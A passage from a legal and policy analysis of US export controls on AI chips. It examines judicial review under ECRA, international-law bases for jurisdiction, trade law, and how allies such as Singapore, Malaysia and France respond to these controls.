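ECRA passes the first step easily because it covers reexports and in-country transfers, which happen only in foreign countries, and expressly mentions foreign persons. Teter accepts this. But under *Morrison*, a statute that applies abroad does so only as far as its terms provide, so a court would still have to decide which foreign-made items Congress meant to cover.

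Another old rule of interpretation is more useful to a challenger: a court should not read an act of Congress to violate the law of nations if any other reading is possible. Chief Justice John Marshall stated it in the Supreme Court's 1804 decision on the *Charming Betsy*, an American-built schooner that its owners had sold to a Danish subject in the Caribbean. The U.S. Navy had seized the ship under a law against trading with French territories. Marshall ordered its return, reasoning that if Congress had wanted an American ship to keep its trading restrictions after a sale to a neutral foreigner, it should have said so plainly.

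The facts are close to those of a resold server. Congress has now made clear that the law covers goods that have left the United States, since "reexport" would mean little otherwise. It was less clear about a chip made in Taiwan that has never been in the United States. If international law does not let a state regulate a foreigner's property because of the tools used to make it, the *Charming Betsy* rule favors Teter's narrow reading of "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". This seems to be the best textual argument against the FDPR, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

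### Why few challenges succeed

A company making this argument must first get a judge to consider it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would normally let a court cancel a rule that is arbitrary or contrary to law, but ECRA exempts BIS from the APA's provisions on judicial review and rulemaking. The main exception under the U.S. Code is for civil penalties.

The exemption is older than ECRA. The 1979 statute had one in almost the same words, but it also declared an intent to involve the public where practicable, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000). The equivalent section of ECRA has no such declaration and requires the President only to tell two congressional committees about amendments in advance.

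A challenger can argue only that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The D.C. Circuit explained how hard this is to prove in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations, which included carrying aircraft parts to a French company on the Entity List. It then sued, arguing that BIS could not hold a courier liable for helping an illegal export without knowing about it. The court rejected the claim, holding that an ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough and that the agency must have openly exceeded a limit that Congress set. It called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a phrase from an earlier case that the Supreme Court repeated in 2025.

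Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List for using forced labor. The mill's owners pointed out that the provision creating the list mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure, but not human rights. The court found that listing the mill was probably lawful under a different provision, which lets the Commerce Department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, because protecting human rights is one of the statute's purposes. The judges added that they owed the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs.

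The owners had asked only for a temporary order, and Teter thinks the court read the statute badly. But while the decision stands, it would help BIS defend a rule on dangerous training. If preventing forced labor in a cotton mill is close enough to the statute's purposes, preventing an engineered epidemic surely is too. The decision also weakens the *Charming Betsy* argument, because the court held that rules of interpretation can settle close cases but cannot supply the "clear and mandatory" prohibition that an *ultra vires* claim needs. A company could therefore persuade a judge that Teter's reading is the better one and still lose. Legion LegalTech's suit over access to Anthropic's models faces the same problem.

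Since then, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) has ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, objects that BIS relies on the broad term "national security" when it lists foreign companies, and that its scope keeps growing without clear justification. But *Loper Bright* interprets the APA's section on judicial review, from which ECRA exempts BIS. The decision will probably matter most when a company challenges a civil penalty. A foreign company would have to break the rule, wait for the fine and refuse to settle before it could use this argument, and few companies will want to. FedEx gave up its right to review when it settled.

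Criminal defendants have also had little success. Cremean surveys prosecutions under earlier export laws and finds that defendants mostly argued that the rules were unconstitutionally vague, and almost never won. Cremean counts FedEx's case as the only challenge under ECRA, but the spinning mill also brought one.

Constitutional claims survive the APA exemption, and one recently succeeded against a different agency. The Pentagon had named Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, a "Chinese military company", which barred it from certain government contracts and damaged its reputation. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A few days earlier, the drone maker DJI had won a partial victory over the same list because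 the Pentagon had published no reasons, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

A company on the Entity List might make Hesai's argument, but it would have to show that the listing took away a comparable legal right. Older decisions also deny constitutional protection to foreign organizations with no property or presence in the United States, which might describe the French developer. Even a successful challenge would bring limited relief, since the court only sent Hesai's case back for a fair procedure, and the Pentagon had already put the company on a new list in June. The argument would not help against section 744.24, because it is a general rule that names no one, so nobody can demand a hearing before it takes effect.

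### The accepted bases of jurisdiction

American courts can uphold a rule that violates international law, because Congress can override international law for domestic purposes, but foreign governments do not have to accept the result. The Restatement (Fourth) requires a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates, and describes the connections that states generally recognize.

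Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate people, property and conduct on its own soil. The United States can therefore control design files leaving California and chips leaving Texas, and can refuse to let them leave unless the buyer accepts conditions. The territorial argument weakens as the goods move on from the United States, and it is weakest for a chip that was never there.

**Nationality.** Under international law, a state can regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States could forbid an American engineer in Paris to work on the French developer's model, and France would have little legal ground for complaint. But ECRA gives BIS power over U.S. persons only for a short list of activities, so BIS would have to connect the engineer's work to something like biological weapons or a foreign military.

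Under the effects principle, a state can regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory, as when a foreign cartel raises prices there. The effect must usually also be direct and reasonably foreseeable. A related principle covers some crimes against a state's nationals abroad, but states have mostly applied it to terrorism and other violence.

**Protection of essential interests.** A state can act against foreigners whose conduct abroad is directed against its security or a few other basic functions of government. The Restatement's examples include espionage, counterfeiting the currency and forging official documents. This basis for jurisdiction fits export controls best, and it is the one American officials rely on.

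Under **universal jurisdiction**, any state can punish a few crimes, such as piracy, genocide and torture, wherever they happen. Training a dangerous AI model isn't one of them, and most countries don't criminalize it. Governments could agree on a treaty that let each of them prosecute it, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

The FDPR depends on the origin of goods or of the technology that made them, which is not among these categories. Ships and aircraft have a nationality because a state registers them and takes responsibility for them. A GPU has no such link to a state. If origin were enough, every country that contributed to a server could regulate its use for as long as it ran. A Dutch lithography machine, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory would subject one server in Kuala Lumpur to three more sets of rules, which might conflict. Origin also has little to do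 with the conduct a state wants to regulate. A French company that trains a model on American-designed chips affects the United States no more than if it had used Chinese ones.

The United States has claimed jurisdiction based on origin for over sixty years, and companies around the world comply, which is some evidence of acceptance. But customary international law comes from what states do because they think the law requires or permits it, and a company that complies to keep its suppliers is not taking a legal position. Governments have sometimes objected strongly to these claims.

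### The Siberian pipeline

In 1981 West European companies signed contracts to help the Soviet Union build a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometers to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its compressor stations needed large turbines, many with rotors designed by General Electric, which European manufacturers were to build under license.

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even when they sold goods with no American content, and to independent foreign companies that made equipment using American technology under license. The new rules applied to contracts and licenses that companies had already signed.

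The European Community, the EU's forerunner, sent Washington legal comments in August. It argued that the rules had no basis in territory, because they regulated companies in Europe. It also argued that they had no basis in nationality, because a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. On the technology rule, it wrote, "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". On this view, a turbine built in Scotland was not American merely because a General Electric engineer had designed its rotor.

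The Community also rejected the effects argument, since a sale from Europe to the Soviet Union did no direct and foreseeable harm inside the United States. It pointed out that Reagan had used his foreign policy powers rather than his national security powers, which made the protective principle hard to invoke. American officials could reply that many of the European licensees had agreed by contract to follow U.S. export rules. The Community objected to that practice too, because it did not think private contracts should be used to enlist European companies in American foreign policy.

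A Dutch court dealt with the subsidiary rule a month later. Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, a French company, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. Oil companies use geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to look for deposits. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, refused to deliver because of the embargo.

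On September 17 the president of the district court in The Hague ordered delivery, with a daily penalty for failing to comply. Dutch law governed the contract, but the judge was willing to take account of American law if the United States had jurisdiction under international law. He found that Sensor was a Dutch company, a view supported by a 1956 treaty in which the two countries agreed to recognize companies set up under each other's law. He also found that the protective principle did not cover the foreign policy aims behind the embargo, and he did not see how selling geophones to the Soviet Union could have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

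*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* is the court decision lawyers most often cite against American export rules, but it was an urgent ruling by a trial court. The American claim to jurisdiction rested on who owned the company, so the judge did not have to decide whether American technology in a product would have been enough. The Community's comments dealt with that question more directly, but they were one side's legal position.

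Governments settled the rest of the dispute. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and Britain told companies there not to comply with the embargo. The Commerce Department then cut several European companies off from American goods, and an American court refused to protect Dresser from the consequences. On November 13 Reagan lifted the embargo, announcing that the allies had agreed to coordinate their trade policy toward the Soviet bloc. France said it was not a party to any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and Siberian gas was flowing to France by 1984.

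Congress responded in 1985 by restricting the President's power to break existing contracts through foreign policy controls. ECRA seems to have no general equivalent. The United States never conceded the legal point, so the episode shows only that the allies rejected its position and that Washington decided insisting on it was not worth the consequences. Unlike the turbines, AI chips are listed by BIS for national security reasons, so its officials can at least invoke the protective principle.

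### Trade law

Even a state that has jurisdiction may have promised in a trade treaty not to use it. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids most bans and quotas on exports to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A license requirement for chips going to Malaysia looks like a restriction of that kind. It is less clear how the article applies when the United States restricts shipments from Taiwan, since the article's drafters probably had each country's own exports in mind.

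The United States would defend its chip rules under GATT Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, trade in arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, or a war or other emergency in international relations.

For years American officials argued that no panel could review such a claim. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A member can generally define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Its measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia won because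 the two countries were in something close to a war. The panel added that a government further from armed conflict has to explain its security interests in more detail.

In December 2022, other WTO panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminum tariffs, finding no emergency grave enough to justify them. The United States appealed, but it has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so nobody can hear the appeal and the rulings have no legal force.

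China's complaint about chips would probably end the same way. China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, in December 2022, two months after BIS issued its first large set of chip controls. The United States answered that the WTO is not the place to settle questions of national security. Four years later, the case still appears to be at the consultation stage. Other forums are no better, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s and American law does not let private companies sue over breaches of WTO rules.

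The chip rules are easier to defend on the merits than the steel tariffs, because AI chips have military uses that BIS can describe. But the exception for military supply covers only goods that go, directly or indirectly, to a "military establishment", and many Chinese customers make consumer products such as shopping apps. To justify restricting sales to those customers, the United States would have to argue that its rivalry with China is an emergency, which is at least arguable.

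### Entity-based rules and the protective principle

Teter makes the most detailed recent case that part of the FDPR breaks international law, namely the Entity List versions, which cover products of any type. A rule against selling military equipment to a military buyer would easily fit the protective principle. But the Entity List versions also forbid sales such as that of the European carmaker's sedan, which BIS has never listed as sensitive and which people can buy freely almost everywhere else.

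Seagate's case shows how indirect the link to American technology can be. BIS penalized the company for selling Huawei disk drives with parts it had coated in Singapore, using machines made with controlled American technology. The machines were in Singapore lawfully, and the drives were ordinary commercial goods. Teter thinks that rules relying on such indirect links, applied to hundreds of mainly commercial companies, look more like economic policy than security policy. The government's suspension of its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal with China adds to that impression.

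One weakness in Teter's argument is that it applies a good-faith test from a trade treaty to jurisdiction. The GATT text gives members discretion with the words "which it considers necessary", but the protective principle has no such wording. A foreign judge might therefore be stricter than Teter and ask whether the sale was really directed against American security, a test that few sales of family cars would meet.

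The strongest reply is that states have discretion to judge threats to their own security. They disagree about what those threats are, and international courts very rarely overrule their judgments. A disk drive that is harmless in a home can also store data for a military contractor. If BIS has good reason to think that a company passes goods to the Chinese military, a ban on all sales to that company is easier to enforce and harder to evade than a ban limited to a list of dangerous products.

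Buyers also accept the conditions. The rules are public, and nobody forces TSMC to use American machines or a Malaysian operator to buy Nvidia chips. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty requires it. If the United States can refuse to supply TSMC at all, it seems odd that it cannot supply TSMC on condition that TSMC not supply certain customers.

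This reply is persuasive when a company signs a license and knows its terms. It is weaker when BIS changes the terms afterwards, as it did for a factory that bought American machines in 2015. A private company's consent is also not its government's. The Netherlands might reasonably object to the United States applying American law through a Dutch company's contract, roughly as the European Community did in 1982. And although a state needs no jurisdiction over a foreigner to stop selling to them, it does need jurisdiction to fine or imprison them.

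Even if Teter is right, the rules that matter most for AI training would largely survive. Teter accepts that international law would probably defer to controls on specific products that a government identifies as threats, even if they apply to many buyers. The advanced computing version is such a control because it covers listed chips. BIS would lose much of its power over what listed companies can buy, but would keep its claim to jurisdiction over the GPUs in both test cases.

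### The Malaysian case

Congress gave BIS most of the authority it needs in the Malaysian case. The chips are listed items, renting them to a new customer can change their end use, and ECRA requires the Commerce Department to restrict transfers to end uses that threaten national security. The operator could argue that the FDPR goes beyond the statute, but would probably lose.

The operator would have a better argument in a Malaysian court or a diplomatic note. It is a Malaysian company operating on Malaysian soil, and its customer is Chinese, so only the protective principle gives the United States much of a claim. American officials would argue that a powerful model trained for a Chinese company can strengthen the Chinese military, and that China's government can require its companies to help. Malaysia could answer that renting computers to a commercial developer is nothing like espionage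 or counterfeiting, and that the operator has no hostile purpose.

Malaysia could also point out that BIS is willing to consider sales of the H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to China itself. If some Chinese companies can safely own H200s in Shanghai, it is harder to argue that a similar company endangers the United States by renting H100s in Malaysia. BIS would answer that it reviews those sales one at a time and attaches conditions, and that operators would go through the same review under the new rule. That answer is reasonable if BIS grants licenses to operators with harmless customers, but a policy of refusing nearly all of them would undermine it.

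### Catastrophic risk and the French case

BIS would have to write a new rule to cover the French case, and American courts would probably uphold it. The harder question is whether the model's danger would give the United States jurisdiction under international law. Most of the bases for jurisdiction are easy to rule out, because the developer is French, the training happens in France, and no treaty makes the training a crime.

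The protective principle gives the United States only a weak claim over the French developer. An epidemic could threaten the country as badly as a war, but the principle covers conduct *directed against* a state, and the developer is training its model for a commercial chatbot. American courts have sometimes applied the principle more loosely, for example to foreigners smuggling drugs on the high seas. Applying it to data centers in France, however, would reach into territory that another state governs, unlike the high seas. The claim would be much stronger if the developer were training the model for a government or group that meant to attack the United States, or if it had been told of such a plan and continued anyway.

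The effects principle does not require hostility, so it suits an accident or an indifferent developer better. A contagious pathogen released in Lyon could reach New York within days. But first the developer would have to finish the model and give people access to it, and one of them would have to get past its safeguards, make the pathogen and release it. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the effect is neither direct nor reasonably foreseeable, because it depends on all these steps and on another person's crime.

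A very large harm can be worth regulating even if it is unlikely. Suppose a model trained abroad creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 5 million Americans (both figures are invented). That averages 500 deaths a year, enough to justify a safety regulation in most countries. International law has no settled way to account for such a risk. States have mainly used the effects principle for harms that had already happened or that someone intended, such as those from price-fixing. The United States could argue that a principle meant to protect a state's population should cover an unlikely catastrophe, but it would be asking other states to extend the law.

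The United States would need better evidence than the opinion of worried experts. The most useful evidence would be controlled trials in which people without training attempt the difficult steps of making a pathogen, some with the model and some with only the internet and older models. If those using the model did much better, the model would be adding to the danger. If a published model such as Kimi K3 helped people just as much, stopping the French developer would achieve little. The United States would also have to show how a dangerous person would get access, for example because the developer planned to publish the weights or had failed to secure them. Its case would be stronger if it could show that it had given the evidence to France and that the French authorities had declined to act.

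Most of that evidence becomes available only after training, but a rule on chips has to apply before it. At that stage, the United States could offer test results from the developer's previous model and a forecast of how much better the next one would be. Such a forecast might persuade an ally to investigate, but it is a weak basis for punishing a foreign company for what it does in its own country.

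Trade law leads to a similar conclusion. The exception in Article XXI would be hard to use because there is no emergency in relations between the United States and France and the chips don't supply an army. Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate unjustifiably between countries. A compute limit that also applied to American developers might qualify, but one that exempted companies headquartered in the United States, as the remote access rule does, probably would not.

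The United States might have a better claim against France than against the developer. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to farms in Washington State from a Canadian smelter's fumes. It held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury in another state's territory, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Later decisions developed this into a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders. Nobody has applied the duty to an AI model. If it does apply, France would have to supervise the developer properly, and the United States would owe France the same care over models trained in Texas.

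## How allied and host governments respond

BIS can write a rule for a data center in Malaysia, but it needs the Malaysian government's help to find out whether the operator obeys. A host government can let American officers onto the premises, share its customs records, and prosecute people whose conduct also breaks local law. The most useful step for BIS is for the host government to pass a law that forbids the same conduct as the American rule, because local police and courts then enforce it and nobody can object that the rule is foreign.

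The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, shows how much depends on the host government's help. American officials suspect the company of diverting advanced chips to China, which it denies. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) date the American investigation to 2024 and say that BIS agents checked the company's premises in June 2025 "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) calls the check voluntary and says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on June 24, the day of the check. Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed since February.

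The police suspected that servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then been sent elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. They needed records from the countries at both ends to prove it. From July 2025 they repeatedly asked American authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, but the ministry reports that these requests produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they could not prove an offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations, though they barred her from the country for giving them inaccurate information. They are still investigating the company. A host country that prosecutes under its own law may need evidence that only the United States holds, so the two governments need to help each other.

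### The bargain over chipmaking machines

Allied cooperation has been most successful on chipmaking machines. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of American machines to China, but ASML in the Netherlands and several Japanese companies could still sell theirs. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print finer patterns by projecting light through water. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch relied on a provision of EU export law that lets a member state control goods not on the EU's control list on public security grounds.

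In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines on the ground that they contained controlled American parts. A year later the Dutch government brought the same machines under its own licensing. This changed little for ASML's customers, but ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington, and a Dutch minister decided whether the machines could be exported.

BIS built the same idea into the equipment versions of the foreign direct product rule in December 2024. It exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of Europe, but not machines made in South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. A government that ran suitable controls of its own could spare its companies the American rule. But BIS can change the list of exempt countries by amending a regulation, so the exemption also carries an implicit threat.

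The Netherlands had strong bargaining power because no other country makes ASML's most advanced machines, and it was slow to cooperate. Chinese factories bought heavily while the allied rules were coming into force, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in the first half of 2024. Some of those purchases were older machines that the rules did not cover, but a developer could use a similar delay to finish a training run.

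### The middle tier of the Diffusion Rule

BIS consulted its allies much less before it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and it divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Malaysia | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, plus more for approved companies |
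| Third | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

A middle-tier government could double its national limit by signing a technology security agreement with the United States. American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first group and seventeen in the middle one. A German company could therefore buy as many chips as it liked for Berlin, but a large purchase for its Warsaw office would count against Poland's limit, even though goods normally move between the two countries without a license. Two members of the European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also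 protested.

When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Allied protest was clearly part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part. Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule, and a new administration was glad to drop its predecessor's policy. Along with the national limits, BIS also dropped the security standards and the control on model weights. European governments had mostly complained about the limits and might have accepted some of the other provisions.

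The November 2026 rule also singles out countries, but only five, none of them in Europe. One of them, Thailand, is a formal American ally, but the five together have much less influence in Washington than the EU does.

### Chips for the Gulf, with conditions

The Gulf states had money and electricity and wanted chips, which had required a U.S. license since October 2023, so they were willing to accept conditions. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The two companies signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the U.S. and UAE governments.

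President Trump went further on his visit to the region in May 2025, the same week BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. He and the UAE's president announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centers at least as large as those in the UAE. That November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on the condition that both meet security and reporting requirements.

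These agreements come closest to the license conditions that a safety rule would need, because a foreign company accepted continuing duties and its government backed them. The announced terms govern access to the chips but do not limit what G42 may train. The United States could probably have added a duty to report large training runs without giving up much in those negotiations, since the Gulf states wanted the chips badly and had no frontier developer of their own to protect.

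### Allied users after the June letter

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic affected allied governments as customers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users abroad had no remedy under their contracts when the models went offline. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". They consider the danger to national security a future one, because most successful hacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, but they expect the danger to grow as models become more important to defending networks.

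An obvious response is "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power that a country controls itself. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can achieve only part of this. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. A smaller country can still run models on its own servers, keep its data at home and train specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power within a region and keep open models in reserve. Keeping open models in reserve has political risks, since many of the strongest are Chinese.

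Europe was already planning to expand its computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched Nvidia's H100, such a facility could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40 percent of peak speed. In June the French developer Mistral announced that it would build a computing service near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

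Projects like these protect a country against a letter like the one Anthropic received, because users don't depend on an American company for access to the model. They protect it much less against export controls on chips. The EAR applies to Nvidia GPUs in a state-owned data center just as it does to those in a private one, and the owner will want replacements in a few years. The projects also raise a safety concern, because they increase the number of places outside the United States where someone could train a dangerous model.

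### Singapore: its own law, against deception

Singapore and Malaysia responded quickly to the November 2026 rule. The day after BIS announced it, two Singaporean ministries said they were discussing its scope with American officials, including how to secure "trusted access" for legitimate companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but will not let companies use Singapore to get around them by fraud. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong describing a planned mechanism for sharing information "where America can do its own enforcement". He said this on November 24, hours after the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. He also said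 that Singapore often does not know where chips end up, and that it had not received all the information it requested from Washington.

Prosecutors in Singapore have acted under domestic law. Police opened an investigation after an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. On July 1, 2026 they charged four companies with false representation, and the authorities have seized S$56 million in assets (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). By November 13 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the latest charges are against a company director whose firms allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. The police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. He faces up to ten years in prison on each charge.

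A Singaporean court can impose these serious penalties without any dispute about jurisdiction, but the offense requires dishonesty. An operator that buys its chips honestly and openly rents them to a Chinese developer has defrauded nobody, so the Singaporean approach would not cover the conduct in the Malaysian case if it happened in Singapore.

### Malaysia: permits at the border, few questions inside

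Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, a rule it adopted under American pressure. On October 15, 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as electronic components, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipment was passing through Malaysia from one Asian country to another, so it needed a Malaysian permit. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials link the syndicate behind the shipment to at least five cases, with seized chips worth more than 100 million ringgit in total.

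Malaysia controls AI chips less tightly inside the country. It does not require a license to import them or make data centers reveal who their customers are (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 percent, so its contract terms have been stricter on this point than Malaysian law.

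Malaysia's government has strong reasons not to frighten data-center customers away. Data centers accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

Two days after BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers should comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) adds that he promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He also asked for evidence, such as shipping manifests, before accusing anyone of illegal reexports. On December 1 he told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced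 Nvidia chips, because it could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The government has also ordered the 117 projects not to host, rent capacity to or do business with the seven companies on the Entity List, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports.

That order is real alignment, because it turns an American blacklist into an instruction from Malaysia's own government. Singapore has been careful not to go that far. Johari's request for a list is less convincing, because Malaysia could identify the importers itself by requiring import licenses and learn who uses the chips by making data centers report their customers. The American list would help with shipments that Nvidia or its distributors know about, but it would probably miss second-hand and smuggled chips.

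Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described the limits of Malaysian cooperation on the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would accept a condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Neither condition appears in the remote access rule, which deals with data centers and their customers. Anwar was probably describing wider trade negotiations, so he did not address whether a Malaysian operator may rent 3,250 H100s to a Chinese developer. Johari did, and his answer was to follow the American rule.

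By December 6, Anwar was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" and saying they could affect tens of thousands of workers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he was still negotiating with Washington, had begun talks with Singapore on a joint approach, and wanted a common position from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). That could include Indonesia and Thailand, which face the same license requirement. Brazil, the fifth country, is not an ASEAN member and would have to negotiate separately.

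### The threat behind the rule

BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing and Entity List designations, according to Stan. An import restriction would hurt Malaysia badly, since its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit.

It is unclear what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore says it does not enforce American export controls, yet it has prosecuted more people over diverted servers than most countries. Malaysia has told its data centers to comply but doesn't require them to say who their customers are. BIS could reasonably call either government cooperative or negligent. The vagueness may help American negotiators, because a government that doesn't know what counts as tolerating evasion has a reason to avoid anything that might. It also makes the warning harder for a minister to defend at home,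 where opponents can describe any new control as a response to a threat.

### Alignment or substitution

Supporters of pressure can point to most of these episodes. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls they probably would not have adopted on their own. Malaysia introduced its permit rule after American complaints, and customs officers have enforced it with seizures. The UAE accepted security conditions, and G42 gave up Huawei equipment. Private companies respond even faster than governments. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled by November 13, three days before BIS announced its rule. One said that no lender will finance a company once the United States starts investigating it.

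Critics of American pressure argue that it encourages governments to depend less on American technology. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asian countries as having to choose between American and Chinese technology while also preventing the diversion of restricted chips. Malaysia faced that choice early. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them planned by 2026. The announcement came within a week of BIS's warning about using those chips, and her office withdrew it a day later. The episode fits both views of pressure, since a Malaysian official was interested in an alternative to Nvidia, but American displeasure seems to have been enough to get the announcement withdrawn.

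The evidence for alignment is stronger so far, mainly because there are so few alternatives to American chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. That estimate is old and came from an official with an interest in the controls looking effective, but a Malaysian operator that wants 50,000 chips still has few sellers to choose from. This could change quickly if Chinese factories produce a surplus, and the five countries that now need American permission for every large delivery would be natural customers.

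European spending on sovereign computing only weakly supports the critics' case, because most of it buys American chips. It would support their case much more strongly if European governments began paying for chips designed without American software and made without American machines, which would take many years.

Host governments have also been selective in aligning with US controls. They have acted against smuggling, false declarations and blacklisted companies, which most states already dislike or can easily forbid. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have made it a crime to rent computing power to an ordinary Chinese company. In the Malaysian case, the operator would probably comply because its government has told it to and because it wants more chips. If it did not, BIS would have to act against it from the United States, or persuade Malaysia to treat as an offense something Malaysian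 businesses have done legally for years.

### What French consent would change

In the French case, the government's consent would matter more than any rule BIS could write, because France could regulate the training run directly. Parliament could require a permit for runs above a certain size, or for models that fail a safety test. French officials could then enter the data center, read the developer's records, question its engineers and order the run to stop, even halfway through training if early test results were worrying. Staff at the national AI evaluation institute, which France set up in January 2025, could judge those results. A U.S. chip rule could at most influence the developer's decision by putting its next order of chips at risk.

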